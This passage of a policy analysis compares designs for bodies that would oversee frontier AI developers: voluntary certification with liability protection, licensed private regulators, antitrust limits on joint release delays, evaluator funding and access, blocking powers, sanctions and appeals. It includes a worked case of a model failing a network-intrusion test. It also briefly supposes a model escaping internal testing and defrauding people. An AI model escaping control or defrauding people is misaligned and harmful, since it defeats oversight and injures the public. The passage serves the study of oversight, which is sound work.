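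Ball's 2025 framework makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission would regularly review the private bodies and decide whether to renew their licences.

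The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. This limit is sensible because the developer has the most control over its own tests. Ball also wants to regulate companies instead of individual models, so that the standards can cover research and internal deployment.

Ball defends protecting developers from liability for misuse by comparing AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers aren't normally liable for their customers' crimes. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while an electricity company has no comparable way to block criminal uses of its power. The protection would also remove one reason to improve those refusals, unless the private body's standards provided another. As a compromise, Ball suggests ending full protection above a certain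 level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

California has enacted part of this model. Early versions of its bill SB 813 would have let the state designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and given certified developers some protection in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), which mentions no protection from lawsuits.

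The scheme is voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when the 2025 framework appeared. Without legal protection or a duty to take part, a developer's main reason to volunteer would be its reputation with customers, investors and the public.

A companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. California must create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of conflicting standards. The register will come two years after the White House's deadline for developers to hire auditors, so it can't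 affect which auditors they hire first.

### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

If companies can choose their regulator, regulators are tempted to demand less to win more business, as auditors are when companies choose them. Forest owners can similarly turn to a less demanding certification label. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete only on price and convenience, because the government would revoke the licence of any that fell short on safety.

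Ball adds a penalty for developers. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, even if it behaved well. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

This threat works only if the government can spot a lenient regulator before a disaster, and the accident record won't help much. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% under a strict regulator and 1% under a lenient one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 99.5% under the strict regulator and 95.1% (0.99⁵) under the lenient one. The government would have to repeat some of the regulators' tests itself, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, or plant known flaws to see which regulators found them.

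Paying private regulators can help if the government can detect what they miss. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of regulatory markets, compares two ways for a government to pay them. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour destabilises the market, presumably because a regulator whose customers all behave well earns nothing. Paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour works better, and developers take more care when they expect to be caught. These findings come from a mathematical model rather than an experiment.

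A government may also be afraid to use its power. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because Arthur Andersen's collapse had left only four large firms. If one licensed regulator covered three of the five leading AI developers, revoking that regulator's licence would disrupt most of the industry, and the government might depend on those developers' models. A threat to suspend the regulator's right to take new customers would be a more believable first step.

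Hadfield and Clark cite two cases in which governments neglected this job. No regulator formally supervised the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. American aviation officials relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and oversight was badly underfunded before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

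Even with good supervision, a voluntary scheme can't be very strict. If protection from lawsuits saves a developer $200 million a year and the certificate adds $100 million in profit, the developer will leave once the standards cost it more than $300 million a year. Delaying a major model could easily cost more than that. Compulsory membership removes this limit, which is a strong argument for Hadfield and Clark's version over Ball's.

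### When may rivals agree to hold back a model?

A developer can delay its own model as long as it likes. But if several developers agree to delay theirs, they risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers or rivals who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies can also use cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than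 the law required.

Joint safety standards are easier to defend, since courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Courts also look at how the companies used the process. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 recruits, who voted down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court later ruled that competition law applied to their conduct. A 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

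The Standards Authority could therefore probably publish tests, certify auditors and report results with modest legal risk, as long as each developer decided for itself what to release. A binding promise not to release any model that failed would be riskier. An agreement among cloud companies to stop serving a developer that broke the rules would also be riskier, because a court could treat it as a boycott. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly can raise competition problems, and suggests that a government or private regulator act as a go-between.

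Government supervision can protect agreements among competitors from competition law. Courts have allowed some otherwise illegal agreements among brokers because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A state can also shield private conduct from federal competition law, but only if it has a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises that conduct. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to a North Carolina board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. California would face the same test if it let a body controlled by developers decide when their competitors could release a model.

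Congress could exempt safety delays from competition law if a public agency had approved them, while excluding agreements on prices or customers. The Defense Production Act offers a quicker but narrower route. It gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. President Trump's praise for the White House accord does not provide this defence, and neither does a standards body that, The Information reports, the three founders plan to run without government oversight.

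## Which design features would let an AI body constrain frontier developers?

An AI body could constrain frontier developers most reliably if the law required them to get its approval before releasing their most capable models or using them widely inside the company. The body would also need evaluators whom the developers neither choose nor pay, and guaranteed access to unreleased models. A balanced board could stop developers from weakening the rules, but there is little evidence that balance alone changes what companies do.

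Only one of the ten features in the table has support from an experiment.

| Feature | Historical case for it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced seats and votes | FSC's chambers stop companies from passing rules alone, but forests did no better under FSC than under PEFC | Comparison, which found no benefit |
| Independent public members | FINRA's board appoints its own public members, and some had careers in finance | Single case |
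| Funding the company doesn't control | Gujarat's reformed audits cut false reports of compliance by about 80% | Experiment, though it tested several changes together |
| Guaranteed access | GNI's board cleared Yahoo a few months before news of a secret email search | Single case |
| Publication | FINRA's public records let economists measure repeat misconduct | Single case |
| Power to delay or block | A federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom reactors after years of criticism from INPO had failed | Single case |
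| Graded sanctions | Responsible Care threatened only expulsion, never used it in the 1990s, and did not cut members' emissions | Comparison, but of the whole programme |
| High cost of leaving | The four strictest of seven private regulators were those that companies could least afford to defy | Comparison of seven cases |
| Complaints and appeal | Namecheap won its case against ICANN, and the contracts stayed the same | Single case |
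| Outside review of the body | ICANN refused the .org sale after California's attorney general stepped in | Single case |

### Seats, votes and who may fill them

Developers can block rules without holding most of the seats. Suppose a board has five members from developers, five from civil society and five independent technical experts. If a new rule needs two thirds of the votes, developers need only one ally to block it. If it needs a simple majority, they need three allies. An AI body should therefore give each group a third of the votes, adopt safety rules by simple majority, and keep developers out of decisions on individual models. The main drawback is that outsiders could pass a rule that developers know to be unworkable.

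A public seat does little good if the person in it depends on developers. In November 2026 a group of critics signed a statement that called Anthropic unsafe. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes one of them, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, as writing that numerous safety groups had privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. Hendrycks did not name the groups, so outsiders can't check the claim, but any group whose donors own shares in a developer has a reason to be careful about criticizing it.

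The body could let outside organisations choose its public members, and bar anyone who has received pay, shares or grants from a developer in the past three years from those seats. The ban would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject. The working group for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible scientific advisers, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarises The Information's reporting. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Both are experts, but Christiano helps oversee OpenAI, one of the Authority's founders, and Barnes runs an evaluator that the Authority might have to certify. They could advise the Authority without holding seats meant for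 the public.

### Money, access and publication

Developers can pay for evaluations if they don't control who gets the money. The body could charge every developer a compulsory levy under a fixed formula, pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them to developers at random. A second team should repeat at least one assessment in five, as in Gujarat. Random assignment will sometimes send a less expert team than the developer would have hired.

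The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes a weaker approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan released a revised version in November. Under the July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result, but the developer would still choose the auditor.

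Access should begin before a developer first uses a model internally, and only the body should be able to end it. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The July bill would go further by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The main drawback of so much access is the risk of leaks and theft. For the annual audits, the bill would let developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on the premises.

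Evaluators should publish their findings within a fixed time, and someone other than the developer should decide what to remove. The July bill sets a 30-day deadline for a redacted audit report, but it would let the developer make the redactions, as long as it describes and justifies each one. The bill is also inconsistent about whether the government would see the full report. One clause gives officials the redacted version, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer has redacted. One drawback of publication is that staff may write less down if they expect outsiders to read their records.

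### Power to stop a model

The most important detail in a power to block releases is what happens if the regulator does nothing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so an unapproved model would have to wait. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release its model unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered it not to. Requiring approval is safer, especially when officials are short of staff or reluctant to offend a large company.

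A precise rule would forbid a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally beyond the testing team, until the body confirmed that the model had passed a short list of published tests. The body would have 30 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but could not treat silence as approval. A proposed California initiative contains a similar power. It would let a commission delay some "capability expansions" in models, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

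The main drawback is that safe models would have to wait too. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. It will fail 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of the failures will be false alarms. If a second team repeats the test and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, about 8 dangerous models and 2 safe ones will fail both times. Blocking only those models would clear most of the safe ones, but would let about 2 dangerous models through instead of 1. A quick second test is therefore worth having, but the body should be slow to clear a model that failed the first test just because it passed the second.

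Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing AI model releases without specifying its criteria (ARI 2026). If that is right, a law would partly replace an informal veto with one that developers could predict and challenge.

### Sanctions and the cost of leaving

An AI body needs penalties between a warning and a ban, or it will hesitate to punish anyone. It could first order a developer to fix a problem by a set date. If the developer missed the deadline, the body could make that public, then fine the company for each further day, and finally suspend the model. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a requirement that companies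 fix the problems testers find.

Fines have to be large to matter. The highest fine in the July bill is $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order. A single violation lasting a year would bring $3.65 billion in fines, about 0.3% of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably worry executives more. Each step in a series of graded sanctions also gives a company that refuses to comply more time, so the body should be able to skip steps in an emergency.

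An AI body also needs a way to discipline evaluators. One version of California's SB 813, as described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called for procedures to suspend or end an AI auditor's registration.

Any developer that trains powerful models should owe these duties, whether or not it has joined an organization. The July bill follows this principle but leaves gaps. A large developer would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but the fine for not registering is only $10,000 a day. Independent verification would cover only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would not be covered.

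The main drawback of compulsory rules is that they can protect established companies from new ones. According to 李, some people in the industry already fear that the Standards Authority will keep competitors, especially developers of open models, out of standard-setting. A law that forced those competitors to follow the Authority's standards would make the problem worse unless they also had a say in setting them.

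### Appeals, and a check on the body itself

An appeal must be able to change a decision while the decision still matters. An ICANN review over the domain ending .persiangulf closed in January 2026 after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees. Sophia Bekele writes in CircleID that nobody had noticed that the company behind the claim had been dissolved in 2018.

An AI body should let anyone complain, including a developer's employees and people its models have harmed. A separate panel should have 30 days to confirm, change or cancel the body's decisions, and any block should stay in place during the review, even though a developer with a good case would lose sales while it waits. The July bill gives members of the public a confidential way to report safety incidents, but it would require officials to review only developers' reports, not the public's.

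A public agency should supervise the body, with power to change its rules and remove its directors. The agency should also give evaluators models with known flaws and publish how many of the flaws they find. Under the July bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were independent of the industry. Congress would then have to act on the findings.

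Supervisors, however, may put other aims ahead of safety. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, joined the White House's AI task force while his agency was investigating several of the companies. One official at the agency said the country needed to win the AI race "absolutely". A government with that view might weaken a strict regulator. The July bill offers some protection by letting state attorneys general sue developers over certain violations, so a single administration couldn't stop all enforcement.

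### A model fails ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 11 March. On 1 March outside evaluators report that it broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks, above the agreed limit of 10. The developer objects that the evaluators switched off safeguards that its customers can't remove. With the safeguards on, the model broke into only three networks. The evaluators reply that criminals often get around safeguards.

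**Under a voluntary pledge**, such as the White House accord, the evaluators tell the developer's safety team. The developer's board committee may hear about the result, but none of the accord's published commitments requires the company to tell the government. The chief executive decides, perhaps within a day, and can rely on whichever test result is more favorable. If the company releases the model on 11 March, it faces no penalty under the accord. The evaluators might publish their result if their contract allows it, and the company might lose some customers.

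A cautious chief executive could postpone the release, but would have to consider politics as well as lost sales. Austin says that shortly before President Trump praised the accord, he threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The accord appears to approve regular meetings on safety, but Austin warns that the administration could still use competition law against coordination it dislikes. The developer would therefore risk legal action by asking its rivals to wait too.

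**Under an industry authority without state backing**, more people would learn of the failure. The Standards Authority has not published its powers, and its planners have not decided whether it will run tests itself, so this example assumes that its founders give it strong powers. Members must report failed tests within three days, and an expert panel settles disputes within six weeks. The panel hears about the model by 4 March and asks the developer to wait until mid-April.

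The developer can refuse to wait. If six weeks of delay would cost it $1.2 billion and expulsion only $500 million, it will make more money by releasing the model and accepting expulsion. If large customers and insurers insisted on membership, expulsion might cost $2 billion and the developer would wait. The founders could also write the duty to wait into a contract that a court would enforce, though a binding agreement among competitors to hold back products carries legal risk. If the developer had never joined, the panel couldn't hear a case against it. 李 reports that the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

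**If the law requires the body's approval**, the release stops automatically. The evaluators report the failure on 2 March, and the body assigns a second team, which finishes on 19 March. A panel rules a week later. Repeating the test can reveal a mistake in the first team's work, but it can't settle whether safeguards should be on or off during the test. Unless the body's rules already answer that question, the panel will be making policy under pressure from a company that is losing money every day.

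If the panel clears the model, the developer has lost 15 days. Otherwise, the developer can fix the model or appeal to a court, but cannot release it in the meantime. A developer that released it anyway would face daily fines and a court order to withdraw the model, and its executives might face prosecution. Withdrawal would work only if the developer had not published the model's weights.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make the outcome less certain. A licensed verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier might hesitate to call the risk imminent with the test in dispute. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 9 March, it would last 45 days, until 23 April, and a final order could then block the model for another 90 days. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary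 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer could release the model on 11 March, and no other federal official could stop it on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Two days is very little time for a new office to understand such a dispute. A critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If the office has too few technical staff, the Secretary would have to rely on the evaluators or the developer, the two sides that disagree.

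### One authority or several?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to divide the work among separate institutions, so that no company can pay for the rules that bind it. All funding for standards that define "safe" and "tested" would come from outside the industry. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain. Organisations with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest RAND for its experience with classified research, alongside a group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology for its knowledge of civil rights.

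Splitting the work among institutions funded from outside the industry would prevent the main conflict of interest in the Standards Authority, whose founders would set the standards and decide who may check them. But the money would have to come from taxpayers or donors, and some donors may own shares in developers. Splitting the work also makes it easier for each institution to blame another. FINRA, by contrast, writes rules, inspects brokerages and punishes them itself, and it has expelled many firms. Separate institutions would need a clear rule about which one makes the final decision on a model.

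The three authors also want the body to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of assessing one model at one point in time, because models change quickly and tests soon become outdated. They are right about the tests, but auditors also certified processes under Responsible Care, and researchers found no effect on emissions. An AI body could check processes and still set firm limits for a few dangerous abilities, while admitting that those limits are provisional.

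In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) objects to a single international authority. In September more than 30 countries, mostly European, signed a call for stronger controls on frontier AI that proposed exploring a new global institution. Komaitis would rather build up many national and regional evaluators and connect them through common standards. The example is internet security, where incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and industries after the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988. From 1990 a forum called FIRST helped these teams share information.

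A network has advantages for detection. A developer would find it harder to win over ten evaluators than one, and a team in Nairobi might notice failures in local languages that a team in California would miss. But the internet teams mostly shared the goal of stopping attacks, and they didn't need to make a powerful company give up a profitable release. To do that, a network of evaluators would need at least one member with legal power over the developer. Each additional team with access to unreleased models would also give spies another target, which is partly why Komaitis wants evaluators to earn accreditation and receive only controlled access.

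### Inclusion and speed

Austin argues that a few executives and officials are making decisions that belong to the public, and that any AI body must be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The polls show strong demand for oversight, but not that people want seats on a board or that a few public members would represent them well.

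Supporters of private verifiers worry more about speed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), in a document about an earlier draft of the bill, called such organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Private bodies can hire faster and pay more, but ICANN's long policy disputes suggest speed depends more on who can block a decision than on who owns the organisation.

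An AI body could assign slow and fast decisions to separate groups. A broad board, with public members, would decide how much risk is acceptable and which tests a model must pass. A small expert panel would apply those rules to each model within days. The public would have less influence on urgent cases but more on how much risk is acceptable, a question experts have no special right to answer. The board would still need deadlines for updating its rules, or the panel would soon be enforcing outdated ones.

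California may test whether a state can move faster than Congress. A report for Governor Gavin Newsom in November recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and be able to order emergency shutdowns. It also proposed letting the state cap AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators, was one of the expert advisers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who as attorney general urged ICANN to reject the .org sale, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

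### Secrets and expertise

Some test results would help attackers if the body published them, but a body that kept everything secret would be hard to trust. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want to set the boundaries before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more when the limits are undefined. A few public members with security clearances should be able to read everything and say publicly whether the ratings match the evidence. These members could be wrong or too trusting, but without them the public would have to rely entirely on the people who made the decision.

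Expertise is harder to separate from the industry, because most people who can test frontier models work for developers or may want to. Elon Musk has suggested that leading companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals have the necessary skill, and INPO gained a lot from inspectors who ran reactors themselves. But nuclear operators competed with one another much less than AI companies do. An AI company testing a rival's model might exaggerate a failure in order to delay the product, learn the rival's secrets, or go easy on the rival in the hope of similar treatment.

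Developers' staff could help build the testing tools and explain the model, while people who don't work for any developer judge the result. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal calls for making evaluation a stable profession, with scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules, so that a job at an evaluator is not just a step towards a job at a developer. A two-year ban on evaluators joining a company they have assessed would help, but it would also discourage some good applicants, so the body would have to pay well.

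### Should an AI body copy ICANN?

Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who has held several roles at ICANN, and Sophia Bekele, who won a review against ICANN, have argued over whether it is a model for AI, but neither now wants to copy it. Bekele accused Mok of offering ICANN as a model while ignoring people who had won their cases and gained nothing. In a comment below the CircleID article, Mok replied that she had misread him and that his answer was "no". Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN "another potential model".

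They still disagree about what the internet's history can teach. Mok grants that civil society's role in ICANN is imperfect but values its presence from the beginning, which he thinks AI governance lacks. Bekele thinks participation can hide exclusion, and wants a new institution that can examine staff misconduct as well as board decisions and in which poorer countries help write the rules. A seat at ICANN would not have given Bekele's company a remedy, so the demand for an effective complaints system is sound even if some of Bekele's other charges are hard to verify.

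Mok (2026), in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?*, explains why ICANN's creation would be hard to repeat. At the time, most governments knew little about the internet, today's technology giants were small or did not exist, and the United States was willing to hand over control. Governments now see AI as a matter of economic competition and national security. Mok therefore wonders whether there is room for "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics", in which the state makes binding rules that many groups help to shape.

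ICANN has companies agree in advance to obey future policies on certain subjects, and this part of its design would still be worth borrowing. An AI law could list the subjects on which a body may make rules, such as testing, security and incident reports, and require developers to follow each new rule once the supervising agency approves it. The body could then update its tests without returning to Congress. Developers should not get the blocking votes that registries and registrars have at ICANN.
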